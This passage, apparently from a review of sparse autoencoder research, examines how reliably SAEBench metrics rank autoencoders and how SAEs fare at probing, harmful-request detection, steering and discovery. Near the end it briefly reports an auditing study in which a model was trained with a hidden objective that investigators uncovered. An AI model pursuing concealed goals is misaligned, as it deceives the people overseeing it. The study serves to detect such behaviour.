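The decline is also evidence against the metrics only if training improves the property they measure. An SAE scores higher on SCR and TPP when it keeps a concept in few latents. Longer training might split concepts into more specialized latents, as greater width does, and the lower scores would then be accurate. But splitting should lower scores most when the test removes only a few latents, and TPP fell consistently only when the test removed many. Splitting therefore doesn't explain the TPP result well, although it might explain some of the decline in SCR.

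### Telling similar SAEs apart

Chanin used the same four SAEs to measure how clearly each metric separates designs. For each metric, Chanin removed the overall trend, then divided the spread of the SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation of one SAE's score between neighbouring snapshots. Squared reconstruction error had a ratio of 14.2, far above every metric designed to measure something other than reconstruction. The ratio was 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for ordinary probing with one latent, 2.6 for RAVEL disentanglement and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

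SCR had a ratio of 3.5 to 3.9 with up to 20 latents removed, better than RAVEL or automated interpretability. This fits the 2024 claim by the developers of SCR and TPP that the metrics "effectively differentiate" SAE designs and training settings. The claim appears in an abstract reproduced by MATS, a research training programme. However, a metric can consistently differentiate SAEs and still give the wrong one a higher score.

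Researchers more often compare SAEs that are nearly alike. To imitate this, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested subset sizes, from one to four, the training program drew at random at each step. He trained each variant for 300 million tokens from three random seeds, which let him divide the variation in every score into three parts:

$$\text{share}_{\text{variant}} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snapshot}}}$$

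$V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance between the four variants' average scores, $V_{\text{seed}}$ the variance between training seeds of the same variant, and $V_{\text{snapshot}}$ the variance between snapshots of the same training run. In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
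| Squared reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Only seven of the 34 scores passed 0.20. Four are basic measurements: squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. For ordinary probing with one latent, the random training seed mattered about 14 times as much as the choice of variant.

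The success of sae-probes depended on the number of latents. With 2, 10 or 16 latents its share was only 0.14 to 0.17, and with 16 latents each training seed produced a different winner. With five latents, the variant with two subset sizes scored best in all three seeds. The variant with one subset size always scored best on the basic measurements, so even the steadiest scores don't all rank the same SAE first.

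SCR top-10 and TPP top-10 also had a different winner for each seed. Winners picked at random would all differ 38% of the time, so this is weak evidence by itself. A low share doesn't always mean the metric is flawed, because the variants may be equally good. But a researcher who trained each variant once and ran SCR would see a winner, and another seed could easily produce a different one.

Chanin also compared how the different metrics ranked the SAEs. The average Spearman correlation between rankings was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. These correlations are coarse because each ranking has only four entries, so swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8. Among the similar SAEs, the correlation between sparse probing with one latent and with ten was −0.4, although both are settings of the same test. The 0.44 average may overstate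 the agreement between different kinds of test, because the 30 scores behind it include several settings of the same metric.

### Comparison with known features

A metric could pass the first two checks and still measure the wrong thing. For the third check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's synthetic data, using each of the five designs from the original SynthSAEBench study at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so the 4,096 most common features count as within its range.

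He then built synthetic versions of three metrics. A typical probing task is to detect whether a single feature, such as feature 1,347, is firing. Other tasks combine features, because a human concept may not match just one. The concept "is the letter L" might cover separate features for capital and lowercase L. The TPP tasks replace four professions with four sibling features from one tree, and the SCR tasks replace profession and gender with two features from different trees. As a control, some of the probing and TPP tasks use only features outside the SAE's range, so success on them should not depend on how well the SAE has learned its own features.

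The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and MCC, which compares the latents' directions with the true ones. The three columns correspond to probing with 1, 4 and 16 latents, and to removing 10, 100 and 500 latents in TPP and SCR.

| Test | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features within range | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, combinations within range | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
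| Probing, combinations partly outside | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Probing, single features outside | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, within range | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, outside | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, within range | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing is the most reliable of the scores. With 16 latents, its correlation is between 0.49 and 0.87 on tasks within or partly within the SAE's range, but low on single features outside that range. It can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. On single features within range, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on sparse probing, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

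Some of the correlation could also come from L0. As more latents became active, MCC stayed level or rose, while F1, which depends on when latents fire, fell for most designs. A probe score that rose with L0 would therefore appear to follow MCC. On single features with 16 latents, the probe score's correlation with F1 is −0.22, which is consistent with this explanation. On combinations within range it is 0.51, so L0 can't be the whole explanation. The result also supports sparse probing in general more than it supports sae-probes, because the 113 text datasets in sae-probes have no synthetic counterpart.

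TPP top-10 has essentially no correlation with MCC, and its correlation with F1 is −0.69. At every setting, TPP correlates more strongly with MCC on features the SAE isn't supposed to have learned than on those within its range. Chanin suggests that TPP responds to how latents mix the two kinds of feature. The checks also give conflicting results for TPP top-500. Its correlation with MCC is 0.60 here, but its score fell as the SAEs on Gemma trained.

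SCR's ranking of SAEs looks reasonable when the test removes 10 latents but reverses when it removes 500. Even with 10 removed, a perfect SAE did not get the highest score. Chanin built one from the true features, using their directions as the decoder and an encoder that returned their exact strengths, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher. This is probably because a perfect SAE keeps the unwanted concept in one or two latents, but the test still removes 10. The other eight or nine might contain information that the classifier needs.

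Removing 500 latents takes out 12% of a synthetic SAE but less than 1% of one with 65,000 latents, so it is a much harsher test of the smaller SAE. The reversal therefore doesn't show that SCR top-500 ranks SAEs backwards on Gemma. SAEBench reports SCR with 20 latents removed, where the synthetic correlation is still positive. However, the correlation also depends on how the test trains its classifiers. In one set of runs, using 64 examples per training step instead of the usual 16 lowered the correlation for SCR top-10 from 0.79 to 0.54.

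### Altered synthetic data

Chanin repeated the synthetic check on three altered versions of SynthSAEBench to see whether the correlations depended on the original settings. In one version features fire half as often, in another they fire 1.5 times as often, and in the third their strengths vary 2.5 times as much. The table shows correlations with MCC among trained SAEs only.

| Data | SCR top-10 | Probing, single features within range, 16 latents |
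|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Strengths vary more | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Features fire less often | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features fire more often | −0.10 | 1.00 |

Chanin concludes that SCR is fragile because its correlation with MCC ranges from 0.90 to −0.10. But each altered version has only five trained SAEs and one random set of tasks. If a metric ranked five SAEs at random, its correlation with MCC would have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a metric with a moderate true correlation could plausibly produce all three values. The correlation for sparse probing varies about as widely, from 0.00 to 1.00. Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relationship between MCC and L0 in that version, not to a fault in the metric. The same explanation might apply to SCR, so this experiment adds little evidence against it.

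The altered data shows a weakness in the control for sparse probing. When features fire more often, or vary more in strength, the correlation on single features outside the SAE's range rises to about 0.7. Chanin explains that a probe can then detect such a feature through latents for other features that tend to fire with it.

### SAEs with deliberate faults

In another experiment, Chanin damaged a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents in two ways and ran all six evaluations again. In one version he shuffled the decoder, so each latent fired at the right times but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. In the other he replaced the weights with random values and adjusted the thresholds to keep L0 the same. To save compute, he used fewer datasets for ordinary probing and SCR and fewer latents for automated interpretability, so the scores can be compared only with others in this table.

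| Score | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder had no effect on either kind of probing or on automated interpretability, because those tests depend only on when latents fire. An SAE could therefore score well on all three and still be useless for editing a model's activations. The shuffling clearly lowered the SCR and RAVEL scores. The TPP score also fell, but that drop is less certain because the intact SAE's score varied by about 0.03 between runs. Chanin advises against SCR and TPP, and without them RAVEL is the only audited metric that would reveal a bad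 decoder. A researcher could also notice the damage from the reconstruction error.

Absolute scores can be misleading, since the random SAE scores 0.745 on sae-probes without having learned anything. The useful range is the 0.136 between that score and the intact SAE's 0.881, which is still large compared with the noise in sae-probes. Korznikov and colleagues found that some SAEs with random features matched trained ones on probing and automated interpretability, so the size of the gap seems to depend on how the researcher builds the random baseline.

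### Limits of the audit and its reception

All the audit's training runs and damaged SAEs use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and its synthetic check uses no language model. Only the repeat runs include other model families, and they test RAVEL only on Gemma because SAEBench's version has no datasets for other models. The audit's runs match the SAEBench team's published results to within about 0.01, except on SCR top-500, so the failures are unlikely to come from running the benchmark incorrectly.

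RAVEL and automated interpretability have no synthetic check, because RAVEL needs a real model to edit and automated interpretability needs text to describe. Both are repeatable, but the audit can't show whether they follow true quality. The repeatability of automated interpretability may depend on keeping the procedure fixed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, varied the procedure on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Changes in method altered the scores more than changes in SAE design did. Detection, which resembles SAEBench's procedure, was the most stable of the study's four scoring methods.

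No direct replication of the audit or reply to it seems to have appeared, and researchers still use the metrics it rejects. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, studied whether an SAE still works after some of the language model's weights are removed. They argue that SCR, TPP, absorption and the reconstruction measurements are "jointly sufficient" to detect every relevant failure, and use the top-10 versions of SCR and TPP. In the audit, TPP top-10 on the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE averaged 0.037 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which gives a threshold of 0.059 for a reliable difference. By that standard, comparing one run before pruning with one run after couldn't show a reliable difference even if the score fell to zero. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) also uses SCR and TPP, with up to 100 latents removed. *Shaped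 SAEs* (2026), however, reports results on the 113 datasets as well as SAEBench's original probing test.

The audit also weakens one argument for synthetic tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench is realistic partly on the grounds that Matryoshka SAEs do well on both it and SAEBench. The audit rejects two of the five SAEBench metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs scored best, and of the other three it checked only sparse probing against known features. Using SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench's metrics is also somewhat circular, because agreement with SAEBench is part of the evidence that SynthSAEBench is realistic. The repeat runs and training runs avoid this problem because they use no synthetic data.

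## How sparse autoencoders perform on realistic tasks

Chanin's audit couldn't show whether a better benchmark score makes an SAE more useful. Showing this requires comparing SAEs with other methods on tasks people want done. Most published comparisons cover probing and steering (pushing a model's output towards a concept), and SAEs usually perform worse than other methods at both. They look more promising for finding things nobody was looking for in data or models, although there are fewer measurements of this.

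### Probing with scarce, unbalanced or noisy data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected the 113 yes-or-no datasets that the sae-probes metric later used. The tasks include recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and text written by ChatGPT. They ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with TopK SAEs.

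Researchers expected SAEs to help where ordinary probes perform poorly. A probe trained on ten examples, each with thousands of activation values, can easily fit noise. If a few latents already represent the right concepts, a probe that sees only those latents is less likely to fit noise.

Each SAE probe is a logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents, which are chosen the same way as in SAEBench's sparse probing. The alternatives are logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, and a small neural network, all applied to the raw activations. All of these probes use only the last token of the text.

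To test whether SAEs improve results, the researchers trained every method, picked the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. Including SAE probes can lower the test AUROC. For example, if logistic regression scores 0.90 on both sets of data, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data but 0.88 on test data, this procedure picks the SAE probe and the test AUROC falls by 0.02.

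With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested probes on examples that differed systematically from the training data, such as translations into another language, using eight datasets.

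SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. With scarce or unbalanced data, they often scored best on the validation data but did not improve the test results. With flipped labels or shifted examples, the validation data is misleading, so the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

In one of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent has an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase. The latent represents something narrower than the concept the user wanted. The researchers also tried having a language model discard latents that looked irrelevant, but this recovered only a small part of the lost performance.

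Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a biology task. They took each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a text and did the same with each entry of the activation for comparison. Individual entries rarely mean much, so their highest values are a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger one that learns which tokens to read:

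$$\text{score} = \sum_t \text{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ reads the concept. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking maximums over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, and the stronger baseline lowered it to 8.7%. The team says it used 60 datasets here, but the percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46. Either way, these results differ by only a few datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a commentary by the same researchers, reports that early gains for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

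A sparse autoencoder could have correct latents and still do worse than a probe, because the experiments also test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few recognisable concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing. If so, a perfect score on a synthetic benchmark wouldn't ensure that an autoencoder outperforms probes on these tasks.

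### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported results on detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, a task with direct value for safety. They trained probes on 4,046 examples, a mix of harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals. Others appeared inside harmless instructions, such as a request to count the words in the text, so a probe couldn't succeed by spotting dangerous words.

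The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions. The researchers expected a probe on a few latents to do well here because it would have less capacity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

Instead, a linear probe on the raw activations generalized better, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes with five or more latents came close to the linear probe on familiar data but did noticeably worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

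Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions and compared them with probes trained on the original activations. Using the reconstructions lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on the new data, or 0.039 after the extra training on chats. A reconstruction can therefore keep almost all the information useful for a task on one dataset and still lack information useful for the same task on another.

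The linear probe scored nearly perfectly, so an SAE could at best have tied with it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how SAEs would compare on a task where linear probes do less well. Smith and colleagues also used SAEs to help clean the data, as described below, which probably improved the linear probe too.

They could not determine why the latents fell short. Even a perfect SAE may not break harmful intent down into a few simple concepts. Alternatively, the SAE may have missed some of the concepts or mixed them with others. An SAE may also represent misleading cues just as well as relevant ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not favor the relevant ones.

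The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research because of its own result and negative findings from other groups on probing, unlearning and steering. It did not call SAEs useless, and recommended that further work focus on why they fail on practical tasks rather than on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

### Steering towards a chosen concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for making a model include a given concept in its answers. SAE steering adds a multiple of one latent's decoder direction to the activation at each token:

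$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The benchmark takes 500 concepts for each model layer from Neuronpedia, a public website with automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. Each concept therefore has a latent that supposedly represents it, which should favour SAEs. For the supervised methods, a language model writes 144 training examples per concept.

The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads fluently ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

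$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, while one rated 0, 2 and 2 scores 0, so a method gets no credit for fluent answers that leave out the concept. Half of the instructions are used to choose the strength $\alpha$, and the other half to measure the result.

AxBench also tests whether each method can detect the concept in text. The table averages the results over layers, and it also averages the detection results over both models.

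| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, Gemma-2-2B | Steering, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | not tested | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (trains small additions to the weights) | not tested | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction for both tasks) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
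| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting steers models best, and its lead grows with model size, while SAE scores barely change. The comparison somewhat favors prompting because developers train these models to follow prompts. Difference-in-means is a closer match for SAEs because it also adds one direction to the activation. That direction is the average activation over examples with the concept minus the average over examples without it. Difference-in-means beats the SAE on about 59% of concepts.

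Using labelled examples to choose the latent almost closes the gap in detection but doesn't improve steering. Linear probes are also excellent at detection and poor at steering. These results fit the earlier theoretical point that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that writes it. A controlled test of whether latents fire at the right times might therefore predict detection performance well but steering performance badly.

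Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to the automatic descriptions. These tend to be about individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, so a latent could steer effectively towards something that doesn't match its description.

### How the choice of latents changes the verdict

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used many latents that were unsuited to steering. They distinguish latents that detect patterns in the input from latents that influence the output. For example, one latent in layer 8 of a Gemma model fires on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing a phrase that began with "primary". Amplifying a latent for hair in layer 22 instead produces a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

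Their output score identifies the second kind of latent. They first project the latent's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it should promote. They then amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at whichever of those tokens ranks highest in the model's predictions:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

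Here $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If amplifying the latent raises the probability of one of its tokens from almost 0 to 0.8 and makes that token the top-ranked one, the score is about 0.8. The hair latent scores 0.81 and the "primary" latent scores nearly 0.

The table shows AxBench scores on Gemma-2-9B after they removed latents with low output scores.

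| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure is relative to the original AxBench results. Their own unfiltered SAEs already score much higher than those results, so something else in their procedure must also help. Filtering these SAEs raises their score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

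The filter also removes concepts from the SAE score, because AxBench assigns one latent to each concept. The scores for LoRA and prompting still cover all 500 concepts. In a random sample of latents from every layer, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. The filtered score therefore measures SAE steering only on the concepts SAEs handle best, and filtering would not help a user who wants to steer toward a different concept.

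Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with human labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They then looked for latents that fire often on posts with a given tag, using an F1 score adjusted to make common and rare tags comparable. After excluding rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each forum.

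On Gemma-2-9B, SAE steering with these pairs scored about the same as the published LoRA result for several forums, but lower than prompting. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so most of the gain came from the matching. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings on seven of the forums and one layer, and the method also worked on the other four forums and at a second layer.

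The labels account for some of the improvement. Prompting scores also rose, probably because "baseball" is easier for a model to work with than many of the Neuronpedia descriptions. The published LoRA score comes from those harder descriptions, so the tie with LoRA is not a direct comparison. However, ratings for including the concept rose more for SAEs than for prompting, which easier labels alone wouldn't explain.

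Wu and colleagues had also used labelled examples to choose latents, but this didn't help. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues started from a fixed concept and searched for its best latent, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched all combinations of latents and tags and kept the best, so the concepts depended on the SAE. Both results can be correct for the same SAEs. Prompting is the better choice for making a model discuss one particular concept, which is similar to the AxBench task. Jørgensen and Hansen's result is encouraging for the separate question of whether an SAE contains any latents that reliably control the model. However, they describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

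Another way to select latents uses their effect on the model's predictions without reference to any particular tokens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, measure how much amplifying a latent changes the average over the $k$ most likely next tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

They interpret a lower $C_k$ as greater confidence, but $C_k$ can rise when the model becomes more confident. For example, if the probabilities of the two most likely tokens change from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.05, the model has become more certain, but $C_2$ rises from 0.95 to 1.55. The mistake doesn't affect which latents they select, because they rank latents by the size of the change and ignore its direction.

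This method improved steering by an average of 53% over selection by output score on three models. The researchers divided the latents into tiers by the size of the change, tested the tiers, and kept the best one for each SAE, so part of the gain may come from choosing the tier after seeing the results. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering. It reports that latents with directions similar to a trained probe's steer about equally well, which suggests that an SAE may split one useful direction among several latents.

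### Discovering concepts nobody had labelled

Probing and steering both start from a concept the user already has in mind. *Position* (2025), a paper in defence of SAEs, argues that this explains the negative results, since people can also use labels for a known concept to train a supervised method. When they are looking for an unknown concept, they have no labels to train on, but an SAE offers thousands of candidate concepts. The paper suggests using SAEs to look for unknown sources of bias in a model's outputs or unknown predictors of health outcomes.

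Hypothesis generation from text is the most developed use of this kind. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a method by Movva and colleagues that has three steps:

1. An SAE turns the numerical representation of each document into a set of active latents.
2. A statistical model selects the latents that best predict an outcome, such as whether readers clicked on a headline.
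3. A language model compares texts that activate a selected latent with texts that don't, and describes the difference in words.

The description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines with a question get more clicks. The 2026 paper extends the second step to control for other variables. For example, if sports headlines contain more questions and also get more clicks for other reasons, a researcher can control for topic before selecting latents.

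Searching through so many latents will also produce false positives. Among 10,000 latents with no connection to an outcome, about 500 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines SAE concepts with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses. It uses SAEs that other researchers trained on separate text, so the candidate concepts don't depend on the sample under study.

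The automatic descriptions can be wrong even when the latents classify well. On one of the probing datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. It was automatically described as firing on the names of researchers and scientific authors, so a user who trusted the description would have tested the wrong hypothesis.

### Finding faults in datasets and models

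SAEs helped Smith and colleagues at DeepMind find a flaw in their data on harmful requests. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to detect question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless examples included questions, and they reformatted the data. They doubt that they would have found the flaw with linear probes alone. The method also works on data for a larger model that has no SAE, because the flaw is in the data.

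Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in two datasets. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a latent for punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82 because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels. The researchers used three language models to check the labels of 1,000 sentences, and 25% were wrong according to the majority vote. On the sentences with wrong labels, the latent did better than a logistic regression trained on the original labels.

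The team later found both faults without an SAE. For the ChatGPT dataset, they ran the logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. This weakens the claim that SAEs were necessary, but the SAE had already shown the researchers where to look. A fair comparison would give each method to people who don't know about the faults.

In a 2025 study led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic, researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it, with methods that included SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. SAEs clearly contributed to this realistic investigation, but the teams also had other methods, so their success doesn't show how much SAEs added. Smith and colleagues regard this kind of exploratory work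 as one of the most promising uses for SAEs.

SAEs might suit discovery better than monitoring or control because discovery tolerates the missing and overlapping latents that lower their scores on other tasks. An investigator who finds three of ten unknown problems has made progress and can check each finding by other means, whereas a monitor that misses the one relevant concept has failed. However, people can also look for unknown problems by reading examples, prompting the model or asking another model to find patterns, and there is much less evidence that SAEs beat these methods than that they lose to supervised probes.

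SAEs have also helped with some tasks where the concept was known in advance. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which SAEs stopped a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, and damaged its other abilities less than the alternatives did. Smith and colleagues consider that setting somewhat niche, partly because an SAE can easily capture such a simple concept.

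### Studies that compared several SAEs

Researchers can check whether a controlled test's ranking of SAEs predicts performance on a realistic task only if several SAEs have been tested on that task. Most of the studies of probing and steering compared SAEs with other methods, and the SAEs they used varied little.

| Study | Task | SAEs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Probing | Eight designs |
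| Smith and colleagues | Detecting harmful requests | One design with different training data |
| Wu and colleagues | Detection and steering | One public SAE per layer |
| Arad and colleagues | Steering | One public SAE per layer, with different choices of latents |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Steering | Two sparsity levels per layer |
| Wang and colleagues | Steering | 90 SAEs: five designs, six sparsity levels and three models |

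Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU SAE of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024. They used SAEs that the SAEBench team had trained on Gemma-2-2B, each with about 16,000 latents. Newer designs did slightly better at probing with 16 latents, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues warn that reconstruction loss, which newer designs have improved, may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

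A trend over time is a weak way to look for differences between designs, because there might be no trend even if one older design and one newer design were both much better than the rest. The comparison also uses each design's best result across several sparsity levels, which makes a lucky result more likely to count. Still, the comparison shows that a year of new designs brought no large improvement in probing. The probing tasks may also be unable to separate similar designs, since Chanin found that variants of one design are hard to tell apart even with sae-probes.

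The DeepMind team compared SAEs trained on ordinary text with SAEs trained from scratch or fine-tuned on chat conversations. Chat data improved the detection of harmful requests, and the way the team introduced the data made little difference. In one variant, the team reset some latents to random values before fine-tuning. This lowered the automated interpretability score, possibly because the new latents had received too little training to become interpretable in general, but the SAEs still detected harmful requests better than the originals.

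Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity made little difference to steering. This conflicts with the work of Wang and colleagues, who found the clearest link between interpretability and steering in the sparsest SAEs. They scored all 90 of their SAEs with SAEBench's automated interpretability test and with AxBench, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

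Across all 90 SAEs, tau was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). If there are no ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tau was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 and −0.22 at an L0 of about 520, but the negative value could easily be due to chance because there were so few SAEs at that L0.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the interpretability score would help someone choose between designs. Each sparsity level has 15 SAEs, five designs on each of three language models. If latents in one of the models are both easier to describe and easier to steer with, the correlation will be positive even if the score can't rank designs within any one model. Within single models, tau ranged from 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B to 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-3B, but those groups mix designs with very different levels of sparsity.

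Wang and colleagues also tested each SAE on 100 of its own latents, so the target concepts differed between SAEs. If the descriptions from the interpretability test also served as the steering targets, a bad description would lower both the interpretability and steering scores, creating a correlation unrelated to the latents' quality.

After the researchers selected latents by their effect on the model's predictions, the correlation fell to about zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively. However, according to their outline of the method, this analysis used the improvement from selection, not the final steering score. More interpretable SAEs could still steer better after selection, even if they improved no more than others.

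## Findings from simple settings checked on language models

Few studies have tried several SAEs on a realistic task, but many findings from controlled tests can be compared with a language-model result, usually on a proxy metric. A controlled result counts as a correct prediction only if it agrees with the language-model result and came first. Someone who builds a test after seeing the language-model result can choose settings that reproduce it, even without meaning to.

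### p-annealing and width, from chess to Gemma

Karvonen and colleagues introduced p-annealing in a 2024 board-game study, where p-annealed SAEs consistently beat SAEs with an ordinary L1 penalty, both on the standard measurements and on coverage. A year later, in SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues tested both kinds on Gemma-2-2B, and ReLU SAEs with the ordinary penalty came last on five metrics. The direction of the board-game result therefore held on those metrics, but this is a modest success because every other newer design also beat the ReLU SAEs on them.

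On chess, p-annealed SAEs roughly matched Gated SAEs on coverage but recovered less of the loss. On Gemma, at an L0 below 100, Gated SAEs ranked fourth of seven on reconstruction and p-annealed SAEs ranked sixth. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most designs reconstructed nearly equally well, but p-annealed and ReLU SAEs still lagged. On absorption, though, p-annealed SAEs consistently did better than Gated SAEs.

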